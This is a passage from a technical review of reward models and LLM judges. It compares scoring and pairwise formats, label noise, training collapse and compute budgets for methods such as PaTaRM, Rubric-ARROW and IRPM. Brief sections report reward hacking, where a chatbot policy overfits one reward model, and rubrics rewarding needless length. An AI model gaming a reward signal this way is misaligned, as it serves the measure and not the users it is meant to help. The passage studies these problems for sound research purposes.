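| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | InfoBench | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 66.5 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval | 57.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | InfoBench | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | IFEval | 78.7 | 80.4 | 79.9 |

PaTaRM was clearly better at choosing among the weaker model's answers. With GPT-4o-mini's answers, the two 8B reward models were nearly equal, and the IFEval difference was three prompts out of 541. The 14B PaTaRM judge beat its Bradley-Terry counterpart on every test with these answers, by about a point or less.

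The gains from policy training look larger. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the 8B judge's scores as rewards. The policy's average on IFEval rose from 40.1 to 49.2, compared with 46.7 for a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model. On InfoBench it rose from 66.7 to 84.3, compared with 78.7. Qwen3-14B had less room to improve, and rose from 89.0 to 90.9 on IFEval, compared with 89.8 with Skywork.

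This comparison is less fair than the best-of-8 test. The Skywork model comes from the Llama family, while PaTaRM and the policies are Qwen models. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can hurt RLHF. PaTaRM's prompt also contained fixed criteria for following instructions, which is what IFEval and InfoBench measure, and a scalar model can't use written criteria. Policy scores for the matched Bradley-Terry models would have made the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report them.

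On maths, training with PaTaRM worked slightly better than training with a rule-based reward. Qwen3-8B reached 94.3% with PaTaRM on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 90.6% with the rule and 93.7% with Skywork. On the harder Math-500, it reached 95.2% with PaTaRM and 95.0% with the rule, a difference of one problem. Jian and colleagues suggest that the judge can recognise partly correct reasoning. But all these policies trained for only 96 steps, so the judge may have sped up early learning without raising final accuracy.

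### Wrong labels

To test robustness, Jian and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preference labels. With 10% or 20% flipped, PaTaRM's best RewardBench accuracy was slightly higher than with clean labels, while the Bradley-Terry model's declined. They suggest that a little noise stops the judge from relying on shortcuts.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Suppose a judge gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label. With 20% of the labels flipped, a right verdict earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so training still pushes the judge in the right direction, but more weakly. Tolerance of mild noise is also not special to PaTaRM, since an ordinary pairwise judge in the same paper peaked at 87.2% both with clean labels and with 20% flipped.

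When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so right and wrong verdicts receive the same reward on average. The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise judge both fell to chance accuracy. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then partly recovered. This recovery can't have come from the labels. Jian and colleagues attribute it to ranking ability left over from the initial fine-tuning, which they think averaging several scores helps preserve. The result is interesting, but developers wouldn't knowingly train on such data.

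Real labelling errors are also more common in close pairs, where people disagree most. Song and colleagues found that dropping pairs whose winner was at most "slightly better" raised their 8B judge's average on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%, even though it left far fewer pairs to train on. A developer whose comparisons record how much better the winner was can apply this filter without further labelling.

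### When training collapses

When Jian and colleagues replaced the rewards of 1.2 and 1.4 with a constant 1.3 for any positive margin, the 8B judge's accuracy collapsed late in training. Their explanation is that when the narrowest lead earns the full reward, training does not push the judge to keep a safe margin, so its rankings become fragile. The constant reward also gives no training signal once every evaluation in a group has a positive margin, whereas the graded reward can still favour a margin of 3 over a margin of 1.

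Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their version with a reward that increased smoothly with the margin collapsed. The judge kept pushing its scores toward the extremes, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation made this worse. Their most accurate version used a constant reward of +1 or −1 and required a margin of more than one point for pairs with a "much better" winner. It trained stably at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

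The two findings are consistent if training should reward a judge for keeping a margin between scores but not for widening it indefinitely. PaTaRM's graded reward stops rising once the margin reaches 2 points, and Song and colleagues' requirement likewise gives no extra reward beyond one point. This explanation is only a guess, because Song and colleagues' constant reward also stayed stable without the requirement and was only about a point less accurate. A developer should at least track the spread of the scores during training and keep earlier checkpoints.

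### Rubric-ARROW

PaTaRM trains one model to both write criteria and apply them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) splits the work between two models, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The rubric writer sees only the prompt when it lists criteria, so the criteria are the same for every response. It labels each criterion as a hard rule (an explicit requirement of the prompt) or a general principle. The judge then reads one response and marks each criterion true or false.

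Counting the true answers would produce many ties, so the score uses the judge's probabilities instead:

score = Σ w_k × (P_k(true) − P_k(false)) / Σ w_k

The weight w_k is 3 for a hard rule and 1 for a principle. Suppose a rubric has one hard rule and two principles, and the judge's probabilities of "true" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for response A and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 for response B. Both responses meet all three criteria, so counting the criteria met would give a tie. The formula gives A a score of (3 × 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/5 = 0.64 and B a score of (3 × 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2)/5 = 0.44.

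Using probabilities instead of counting helped more on InfoBench than on IFBench, both tests of instruction following. Of 488 InfoBench pairs, counting ranked 312 correctly and tied 140, so breaking ties at random would be expected to bring the total to 382. Probabilities ranked 408 correctly. Of 444 IFBench pairs, probabilities ranked 315 correctly, compared with about 312 for counting with ties broken at random.

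Training alternates between the two models. In the first phase, Jiang and colleagues freeze the rubric writer and train the judge with almost the same rule as PaTaRM's. An evaluation earns 1 if it scores the chosen response above the rejected response's average, or the rejected response below the chosen response's average, and 0 otherwise. Because the writer doesn't change during this phase, it can write all the rubrics in advance.

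The second phase trains the writer while the judge stays frozen. The writer produces six rubrics for each prompt, and the judge scores both responses under each rubric. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the chosen response scores higher and −1 otherwise. To discourage padding, the shortest successful rubric gets an extra 0.1 if the successful ones average at least five criteria. The whole cycle runs three times, each time on new comparisons.

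Jiang and colleagues also prove why it helps to compare each score with an average, and the argument applies equally to PaTaRM. If the scores of both responses have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by Δ, the chance that one score falls on the right side of the average of n others is

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is less noisy when one score is compared with the average of four instead of with another single score. When Δ equals σ, this raises the chance of getting the order right from 76.0% to 81.4%.

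Comparisons are the only outside check on either model in these phases. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a rubric that scores more detailed answers higher will earn rewards whether or not readers want the detail.

The judge averaged 73.1% across ten test scores, mostly for chat and instruction following. It led RIFL by 1.4 points and Rubric-RM by 3, the lead that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. Training a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy against the judge with GRPO raised the policy's average over IFEval's four measures from 77.3 to 80.7, compared with 77.9 for one trained against a Skywork model. Its average AlpacaEval win rate rose from about 35% to 50%, compared with 48% for the Skywork-trained policy.

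In best-of-N selection on 100 prompts, the answers chosen by Skywork and Rubric-RM started getting worse beyond eight candidates, while those chosen by Rubric-ARROW stayed close to the best available. Another language model scored the answers, so this result shows agreement with that model, not necessarily with people.

### How much the AI teachers contributed

Rubric-ARROW also learns from a teacher model. Before the alternating phases, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on an existing set of synthetic rubrics and on true-or-false labels from GPT-5-mini. Hu and colleagues first trained on about 2,200 evaluations from Qwen3-Max, then on 5,700 comparisons. These papers report results for the intermediate models, which show how much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

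| Judge | Test | Untrained | After teacher's labels | After comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM, 8B | RewardBench | 78.1 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | RM-Bench | 71.0 | 66.4 | 78.7 |
| CE-RM, 4B | Average of three benchmarks | 72.8 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| Rubric-ARROW, 8B | Average of ten scores | 57.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| IRPM, 8B | RewardBench | 80.5 | No teacher | 85.7 |
| IRPM, 8B | RM-Bench | 73.1 | No teacher | 77.9 |

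In PaTaRM, the teacher's scores did not improve the judge's rankings and made them worse on RM-Bench, so the comparisons account for all of the gain. IRPM's results support this. Its judge started from the same base model as PaTaRM's, used fewer comparisons and no teacher, and was about as accurate. A developer who only needs rankings probably doesn't need teacher scores.

In Rubric-ARROW, by contrast, 12.0 of the 15.8 points came from the stage with GPT-5-mini's labels. Its policies show the same pattern, since the judge from before the alternating phases already raised the policy's IFEval average to 79.0 and its AlpacaEval win rate to 48%. Applying a list of criteria strictly may be a skill that a small model learns more easily from examples than from knowing which response won. Rubric-ARROW's reinforcement learning does use comparisons only, but most of its ability came from the earlier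 labeled stage.

### What a score label would still add

None of these four papers compares the same judge trained with and without human score labels, so they don't directly measure what the labels would contribute. Comparing results across papers can't isolate that contribution either. For example, the Indic-first judge, which used both kinds of label, did better on RM-Bench than any judge in this section, but it is also larger than most of them, uses different data and reads two responses at once.

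Scale is the clearest thing missing from comparisons. A single human rating would distinguish the two sets of scores in the example, where one set is a point higher than the other. If a rater gave the chosen response a 6, the judge's original scores of 9, 7, 6 and 6 would be off by 1 point on average, and the raised scores by 2. A reward with a small penalty for this error would be higher for the original scores, whereas a reward based only on the comparison would be the same for both.

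Rubric-ARROW's scores depend on how demanding the rubric is, although they look more absolute because a score near 1 means the judge has high confidence that the response meets every criterion. An average answer might get 0.8 on a prompt with lenient criteria and 0.3 on one with strict criteria. The rubric writer receives the same reward in both cases as long as the better response scores higher than the worse one.

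Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as calibrated and comparable across sets of candidates. The scores are comparable in that adding a rival answer to the list doesn't change a response's score, whereas it can with judges that read the whole list. But a 7 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 on another. In explaining why the method works, Song and colleagues claim only that it ranks responses consistently for a fixed prompt, and all of their benchmarks test only that.

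Hu and colleagues suggest hybrid supervision as a remedy, using a small number of reliable score labels as anchors during reinforcement learning, but they have not tested it. PaTaRM's data would suit a test because 4,572 of its 38,670 pairs come from HelpSteer2, whose responses already have human helpfulness scores. Adding a score term for only those responses would require no new annotation. Comparing the resulting judge with the original on held-out prompts would show whether a few thousand ratings are enough to fix the scale.

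## The computing cost of training and use

A reward model uses computation when it is trained, when it evaluates answers during policy training, and when it ranks candidate answers once the policy is in use. Developers train each reward model once, but run it again for every policy training run and every batch of prompts. Adding a second kind of label mainly increases the computation needed to train the reward model. Its effect on later computation depends on whether the trained reward model scores answers or compares them.

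### Training a scalar model in stages

Wang and colleagues report the compute for their 70-billion-parameter models in H100 node-hours. Each node has eight GPUs, and they counted three hours on older A100 nodes as one H100 node-hour.

| Training | Node-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, regression on scores | 24 | 192 |
| Scalar model, Bradley-Terry loss | 8 | 64 |
| Written pairwise judge | 32 | 256 |
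| Policy, DPO | 16 | 128 |
| Policy, PPO | 50 | 400 |
| Policy, REINFORCE | 64 | 512 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model, while PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement-learning algorithms that need one. The list omits the staged model, but it should take about 32 node-hours, with 24 for regression and 8 for Bradley-Terry training. That is a third more than regression alone and four times as much as Bradley-Terry training alone. The written judge took 32 node-hours and scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 93.7 for the staged model.

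Regression took three times as much GPU time because it processed three times as many responses. Its two passes over the scores covered about 40,000 responses, while the Bradley-Terry model's single pass over the pairs covered 13,532. Both took about 17 GPU-seconds per response. A developer can therefore estimate the GPU time for a mix of comparisons and scores from the number of responses the network will process, regardless of which loss each one feeds.

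Seventeen seconds is much longer than the arithmetic should take. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does that in about one second. The paper doesn't state whether the node-hours include its search over three learning rates, but even that would explain only part of the difference. Validation and saving a checkpoint every ten steps probably account for some of the rest. The ratios between the methods are therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

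The second stage adds a smaller share of computing time when policy training is included in the total. Regression followed by REINFORCE takes 88 node-hours, and adding the Bradley-Terry stage raises that to 96, or 9% more. For a developer who would otherwise train only on comparisons, the total rises by a third, from 72 to 96 node-hours.

Searching for the extrapolation factor also takes compute. Scoring both responses in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs with 28 candidate models takes about 167,000 forward passes. A forward pass needs about a third as much arithmetic as a training pass, so if the texts are of similar length, the search needs about as much as both training stages together. A smaller validation set would greatly reduce this.

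### Two heads on one network

Using separate comparison and rating models together takes two passes through a large network for every answer. SMORM takes one because it puts both outputs on a shared network. The extra output layer adds almost no computation. With 4,096 features, one overall reward and five attribute scores need only 24,576 weights, while the network has billions. Zhang and colleagues give this saving in computation as one reason for the design.

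When the comparisons and ratings cover different texts, a shared network must process as much text during training as two separate models would in total. In SMORM's smaller data combination, 40,000 pairs contain 80,000 responses and the ratings cover about 20,000 more, so joint training processes about 25% more text than training on the comparisons alone. If the same responses have both labels, the network can compute both losses in one pass, and the second label adds almost no computation.

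### Losses over all pairs

The shortcut that lets value-difference regression avoid going through every pair rests on an identity, which Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024), in *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses*, prove for regression in general. If e_i is the prediction error on response i and ē is the average error, then

(1/N²) × Σ_i Σ_j ½(e_i − e_j)² = (1/N) × Σ_i (e_i − ē)²

The left side sums over all pairs, while the right side is the variance of the errors, which takes time proportional to N to compute. For example, if three responses have errors of 3, 1 and −1, the squared differences between them are 4, 16 and 4. Each occurs twice in the double sum, so the left side is ½ × 48/9 = 8/3. The average error is 1, so the right side is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, which is also 8/3.

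The identity's effect depends on what the average covers. Lee and colleagues apply it within each prompt, which removes each prompt's offset. Zhu and colleagues apply it across a whole batch. When the batch contains different prompts, this removes only one shared constant and keeps the differences between prompts. Zhu and colleagues also add an ordinary regression loss to fix the level, and a third term equal to one minus the correlation between predictions and labels. This third term also takes linear time to compute.

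The shortcut saves very little computation for a reward model built on a language model. One thousand responses make 499,500 pairs, so computing the loss pair by pair takes a few million operations, while a forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token. The shortcut matters more for small models that use stored features, like the linear scorers that Lee and colleagues trained.

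Treating each pair as a separate training example wastes much more computation. Four responses make six pairs, so the network would process 12 responses instead of four. Keeping all the responses to a prompt in one batch and reusing their rewards avoids this for any pairwise loss on a scalar model, including Bradley-Terry.

### Training a written judge

A generative judge must generate an evaluation before training can reward or penalise it, so the compute required depends mainly on how much text it generates. Jian and colleagues timed the reinforcement-learning stage of PaTaRM, their scoring judge, on 16 A100 GPUs.

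| Judge | Length limit | Rollouts per response | Seconds per step | Total hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4k tokens | 4 | 125 | 4.4 | 71 |
| 8B | 4k tokens | 8 | 246 | 8.8 | 140 |
| 8B | 4k tokens | 16 | 486 | 17.3 | 276 |
| 8B | 2k tokens | 16 | 415 | 14.1 | 226 |
| 8B | 1k tokens | 16 | 311 | 11.1 | 177 |
| 14B | 4k tokens | 4 | 277 | 9.9 | 158 |

The GPU-hours assume 16 GPUs throughout. Elsewhere the paper gives 32 GPUs for the 14B judge, which would double its figure to 315.

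The time per step grows almost in proportion to the number of rollouts. With 256 responses per step and four rollouts of each, the judge generates 1,024 evaluations. Generating them and updating the network takes 125 seconds, or about 2 GPU-seconds per evaluation. Cutting the length limit to a quarter reduces the time by only 36%, presumably because most evaluations were already well below the limit.

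Extra rollouts make the reward less noisy, but the benefit shrinks quickly. In the earlier Rubric-ARROW example, going from four rollouts to 16 would take four times the computation and raise the chance of getting the order right only from 81.4% to 83.4%. The full benefit is somewhat larger, because more rollouts also give the judge more evaluations to learn from, but four is still a sensible place to start.

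The timings exclude data preparation, which may have taken more computing than the training. To choose pairs of suitable difficulty, Jian and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each sample eight times, mostly by scoring single responses. If all 73,381 starting pairs went through this filter, the larger model generated up to 1.17 million evaluations, about nine times as many as the 8B judge generated during 128 steps with four rollouts. The teacher's evaluations for the imitation stage required further computing.

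Training a judge to both score and compare takes more compute than training it for only one of these tasks. Each pair gives two inputs for scoring, one per response, and two for comparison if the pair is presented in both orders. With four rollouts per input, the judge generates eight evaluations per pair for scoring, eight for comparison, or 16 for both. The developer can avoid the increase by using half as many pairs for each task, but the judge is then trained on fewer examples of each.

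### Calling the judge during policy training

Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar model uses about as much computation to score a response as to generate one token, while a judge that writes out its evaluation can need hundreds of tokens. The measured difference is much smaller, which makes written judges more practical for reinforcement learning than the estimate suggests, since the judge must evaluate every answer the policy writes.

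| Model size | Step with Bradley-Terry model | Step with PaTaRM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 987 s | 1,230 s | 243 s (25%) |
| 14B | 1,149 s | 1,599 s | 450 s (39%) |

Jian and colleagues label these figures as training times for reward models, but they are almost certainly times for training a policy. The rows for Bradley-Terry models list 16 rollouts, although these models don't generate rollouts. Training the 8B PaTaRM judge with 16 rollouts also took only 486 seconds per step, and the accompanying text refers to downstream experiments. It is unclear whether the sizes refer to the policy or the reward model.

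The text gives four rollouts per prompt, but the table gives 16, which fits the timings better. If these runs also used 16 GPUs and 256 prompts per step, the extra 243 seconds come to 0.95 GPU-seconds per answer with 16 rollouts and 3.8 with four. Training the judge took about 2 GPU-seconds per evaluation, including both writing the evaluation and updating the judge, so writing alone should take less than 2 GPU-seconds.

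The increase is modest because generating answers and updating the policy take up most of each step. It would be larger if the policy wrote short answers or if the judge evaluated each answer several times. At the 8B size, four evaluations per answer would add about 972 seconds and roughly double the step's duration.

Even when the judge evaluates each answer only once, a policy run of 128 steps on 16 GPUs takes an extra 138 GPU-hours. That is almost twice the 71 GPU-hours that the judge's own reinforcement learning took with four rollouts. Each further policy run adds the same amount.

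### Ranking 8 or 16 answers

Scoring N answers separately takes N calls, and comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2. Running each pair in both orders to control position bias doubles the number of comparison calls to N(N − 1). Other schemes make fewer calls by comparing only some of the pairs.

| Method | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 16 answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 8 | 16 | Full ranking |
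| Every pair, one order | 28 | 120 | Full ranking |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 | Full ranking |
| Merge sort, one order | At most 17 | At most 49 | Full ranking |
| Knockout tournament, one order | 7 | 15 | Best answer only |
| Ring, each answer against two neighbours | 8 | 16 | Rough score for each |

For best-of-N selection, a knockout tournament takes one call fewer than scoring each answer separately, but each call processes two answers. The tournament also takes longer, because each round depends on the results of the previous one. Eight answers need three rounds and 16 need four, while separate scores can all be computed at once.

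The main weakness of a knockout is that one wrong verdict against the best answer eliminates it. If the judge prefers the best answer to any rival 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, that answer has a 51% chance of surviving three rounds and a 41% chance of surviving four. Merge sort has a similar weakness because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. Comparing every pair takes more calls to the judge, but it lets correct verdicts outweigh a few wrong ones.

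Separate scoring takes more model calls when one score per response isn't reliable enough. Jian and colleagues saw clear gains from averaging eight evaluations of each response. For eight responses, that takes 64 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. J1's scoring judge needed 32 scores per response on matters of taste, which would take 256 calls for eight responses. Scoring takes fewer calls than comparing pairs when there are 16 responses with one score each, but it can take more for small groups that need many scores per response.

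### Meta's two models

Meta keeps a separate reward model for each format. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's pointwise model scores one response at a time, and its pairwise model reads two responses together and returns the probability that one is better. Both are scalar models that start from Llama 3.1 70B and learn from comparisons, so Meta uses both formats without any score labels.

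Only the pointwise model guides reinforcement learning. For evaluation, Meta uses both models to estimate how often a new chatbot's responses beat the old one's. Each evaluation prompt has two responses, so the pairwise model needs one pass per prompt. In reinforcement learning with 16 responses per prompt, it would need 120 passes per prompt to compare every pair.

The second model therefore requires another training run, some evaluation passes and storage for another 70 billion parameters, about 140 GB at two bytes each. It adds no computation to reinforcement learning. Meta saved money elsewhere by using mostly 8-billion-parameter models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone will continue a conversation, because these were large enough to fit the data.

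The pairwise model was slightly more accurate. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it chose the right response 72.1% to 72.9% of the time, depending on the training labels, compared with 70.6% to 71.0% for the pointwise model. Nie and colleagues also argue that evaluating with both models helps against reward hacking, because a policy that exploits the pointwise model's errors may not be able to exploit the pairwise model's.

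Their clearest example of overfitting doesn't test that argument, because the warning came from comparing reward models trained on different data, not in different formats. The twelfth version of the chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal traffic. In live use, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a sign of overfitting. A developer who can afford only one extra model for checking might get more from training it on different data than in a different format.

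### A budget for a small project

Suppose a developer has 7,000 pairs in which every response also has a score. All models have 8 billion parameters and run on A100s rented at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- Training a scalar model takes 1 GPU-second per response, and scoring with it takes a third of that. The arithmetic alone suggests about 0.4 seconds for training, so this leaves room for validation and checkpoints. Regression makes two passes over the data and Bradley-Terry training makes one.
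- Training a written judge takes 2 GPU-seconds per evaluation, with four rollouts per input and one pass over the data. Using it takes 1 GPU-second per call, whether it scores or compares. This flatters comparisons, which have more to read.
- The policy trains for 128 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Scaling down PaTaRM's timings gives 140 GPU-hours with a scalar reward model.
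- Afterwards, the reward model picks the best of eight answers for 10,000 prompts. The cost of writing those answers is left out.

The middle columns give GPU-hours, rounded.

| Reward model and use | Training it | Policy run | Best-of-8 | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, scores only | 8 | 140 | 7 | 156 | $233 |
| Scalar, scores then comparisons | 12 | 140 | 7 | 159 | $239 |
| Judge trained to score, used to score | 31 | 177 | 22 | 230 | $345 |
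| Judge trained on both formats, used to score | 62 | 177 | 22 | 261 | $392 |
| Judge trained to compare, every pair in both orders | 31 | 395 | 156 | 582 | $873 |
| Judge trained to compare, ring and then knockout | 31 | 177 | 19 | 227 | $341 |

The second stage costs about $6 for the scalar model. It would cost about $34 if NVIDIA's figure of 17 GPU-seconds per response scaled down in proportion to model size. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $3,000 that the comparisons would cost at the annotation prices assumed earlier.

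A judge trained on both formats costs $47, or 14%, more than one trained only to score. Using it costs the same, so the extra money is worth spending only if learning to compare improves the scores. It saves $481 over a judge that compares every pair in both orders, but comparing in a ring or a knockout also avoids that expense, without any change in training. Those methods lose some accuracy, and the developer would have to measure how much.

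The budget does not include money for repeating failed runs or tuning settings. Trying three learning rates would add about $35 for the two-stage scalar model and $187 for the judge trained on both formats.

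## Testing whether a judge works in the format it will be used in

A single benchmark accuracy figure can't show whether training on both formats has improved a judge in the format the developer will use. The six tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a judge that passes one can still fail the next.

| Test | What it can show | What a judge that passes may still get wrong |
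|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when scoring | Whether separate scores put two answers to a prompt in the right order | Direct comparisons, and the level of the scores |
| Accuracy when comparing | Whether the judge picks the better of two answers it reads together | Scores for single answers |
| Cross-format consistency | Whether the separate scores and the direct comparisons agree | Pairs on which both formats make the same mistake |
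| Calibration across prompts | Whether a 7 means the same quality on every prompt | The order of close answers to one prompt |
| Best-of-N | Whether the judge finds the best of several similar answers | Answers that a policy learns to write for this judge |
| Policy training | Whether the policy improves by an independent standard | Results with another policy or algorithm |

The first five tests can share one held-out set of several hundred prompts, with four to eight answers to each from the policy in question, and human scores and comparisons for those answers. The judge should run as it will in use, with the same instructions, length limit and number of scores averaged per answer. A developer who needs only single scores could skip the second and third tests, but those tests help find the cause when the scores are poor.

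### Ties and presentation orders

For the first test, the judge scores each answer alone, and the developer checks whether the answer people preferred scored higher. For the second, the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. An answer wins if the judge picks it both times, and the pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

A judge's reported accuracy depends heavily on how the developer counts ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two thirds of the pairs of answers tied. Where the scores differed, they matched the reference order 67.6% of the time. Accuracy was 55.2% with half credit for ties, and would be roughly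 20% if ties counted as wrong.

Half credit for ties is the best default. It matches best-of-N, where the system picks at random among tied answers. It also treats the two formats alike, because a verdict that flips with the order of the answers is right in one order out of two and so earns half credit as well. Leaving ties out makes sense for a developer who will discard tied pairs anyway, as long as the tie rate appears next to the accuracy. Counting ties as wrong favours the format that ties less often, which was scoring in J1's strict measure.

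GPT-5 did much better when it compared answers directly than when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found ties in 59.8% of pairs with separate scores and 3.9% with comparisons. Counting each tie as half right, accuracy was 60.5% with separate scores and 80.6% with comparisons. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when comparing, and 78.5% of those picks were right. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart, but its scores were too coarse to show it. When a judge has a gap like this, finer scores, such as TrustJudge's averages over score probabilities, are worth trying before a new judge.

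Detecting smaller gaps requires a fairly large test set. If the judge's verdicts differ between the two formats on 15% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.2 points with 1,000 independent pairs and 3.9 points with 100. A gap of 2.5 points is therefore barely detectable with 1,000 pairs and indistinguishable from noise with 100.

### How much a second answer helps

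PaTaRM allows a clean comparison of the two formats because Jian and colleagues tested the same trained judge in both. The judge had learned only to score single answers. When it was given pairs, with suitable instructions but no further training, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% at 8 billion parameters and from 87.2% to 89.7% at 14 billion. The gain at 8 billion is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

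A training-inference gap would have made the judge worse, not better, in the format it wasn't trained on. Training on pairs seems to have mattered little here. A judge in the same paper that was trained on pairs peaked at 87.2%, almost exactly what the 8B PaTaRM reached without such training, although the paper doesn't give that judge's size. The 2.5-point difference more likely comes from what the judge is given as input.

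The RM-Bench results show where the second answer helped:

| RM-Bench section | 8B, scoring | 8B, comparing | 14B, scoring | 14B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.4 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Code | 70.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 76.7 |
| Maths | 90.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Overall | 78.7 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |

Seeing two answers together improved the judge's results by about 8 points in chat, where a second answer can show what the first left out. On safety, the judge did better with one answer at a time, perhaps because the main question is whether the answer should have been a refusal, and a second answer doesn't help decide that.

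Some of the overall gain may come from judging both answers on the same criteria, rather than from the second answer's content. In the showerhead example, PaTaRM used different criteria for the two answers when it scored them separately, but the same four criteria when it saw them together. A judge that scores answers separately could get part of this benefit from a shared list of criteria, as in CE-RM. Ties could also contribute to the gain. If 5% of pairs tied when PaTaRM scored the answers separately, and the benchmark counted those pairs as wrong, giving them half credit would raise the separate-scoring result by 2.5 points. Jian and colleagues don't report a tie rate, but PaTaRM's scores have decimals, which makes exact ties less likely.

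### Extra information or a training fault

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained two image models on the same comparisons to judge vehicles in computer-generated driving videos. One model scored each image alone, and the other took both images as input. On test pairs, the two-image model was right 95% of the time and the single-image model 91%. Both used the same frozen image network and differed only in the small trained part on top.

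Comparison was unusually informative in this experiment because the better image in each pair showed roughly what the worse one should have looked like. Both images showed the same vehicle in the same frame, but the worse one came from a video that the generator had made with less guidance about the scene. A model that sees only one image has to recognise a distorted car without knowing the car's true shape.

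But the single-image model also had a fixable handicap. Its last layer was a sigmoid, which limits scores to between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the largest possible gap of 1 gives a win probability of only σ(1) = 73.1%, so the loss on a pair can never fall below 0.313, however obvious the winner. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of easy pairs further apart, although the limit doesn't cap accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. Retraining the model without the sigmoid would show how many of the four points are due to it.

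The model that read both images computed one value for each order, s₁₂ and s₂₁, and used σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2) as the probability that the first image was better. This prevents position bias, because swapping the images turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.2 and leaves the verdict the same.

In principle, a model that reads both responses can score each one and subtract, so the extra input should never hurt. If such a model does worse than a scoring model with the same data and base model, the cause must lie in its design or training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a judge to read both responses and name the winner. It reached 90.0% on RewardBench, while their scalar model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5%. Training the judge to write out the annotators' reasons as well lowered its accuracy to 88.1%. When the model that reads both responses does better, as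 in ReinDriveGen, the result alone doesn't show whether the gain came from the extra information or from better training.

Comparing isn't always better than scoring, either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had models judge replies to hateful messages both by scoring each reply separately and by comparing pairs directly. It converted the scores into pairwise labels and measured how well each format agreed with reference labels. The difference between the formats was not statistically significant in either of two sets of pairs (p = 0.073 and 0.188). This result is a reason to measure the gap for each task, though it doesn't prove that the formats are equally good.

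### A judge that trained only on pairs

A judge trained only on comparisons can fail almost completely when it must accept or reject single answers. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucination. For every labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a minimally different one meant to have the opposite label, and DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders. The table gives macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the two labels equally, averaged over six criteria.

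| Training | Macro-F1 on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Separately, then merged | 86.6 |
| Both, jointly | 90.4 |

Training on pairs gained 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 for training on single answers. The input gap and the scale gap both contributed to the difference. The pairs-only judge was never trained on single answers, and comparing a passing answer with a failing one doesn't show where the pass mark lies between them. The pairs-only judge may also have never learned to compare well. The second test in the procedure would have shown whether it had, but the researchers tested the judges only on single answers.

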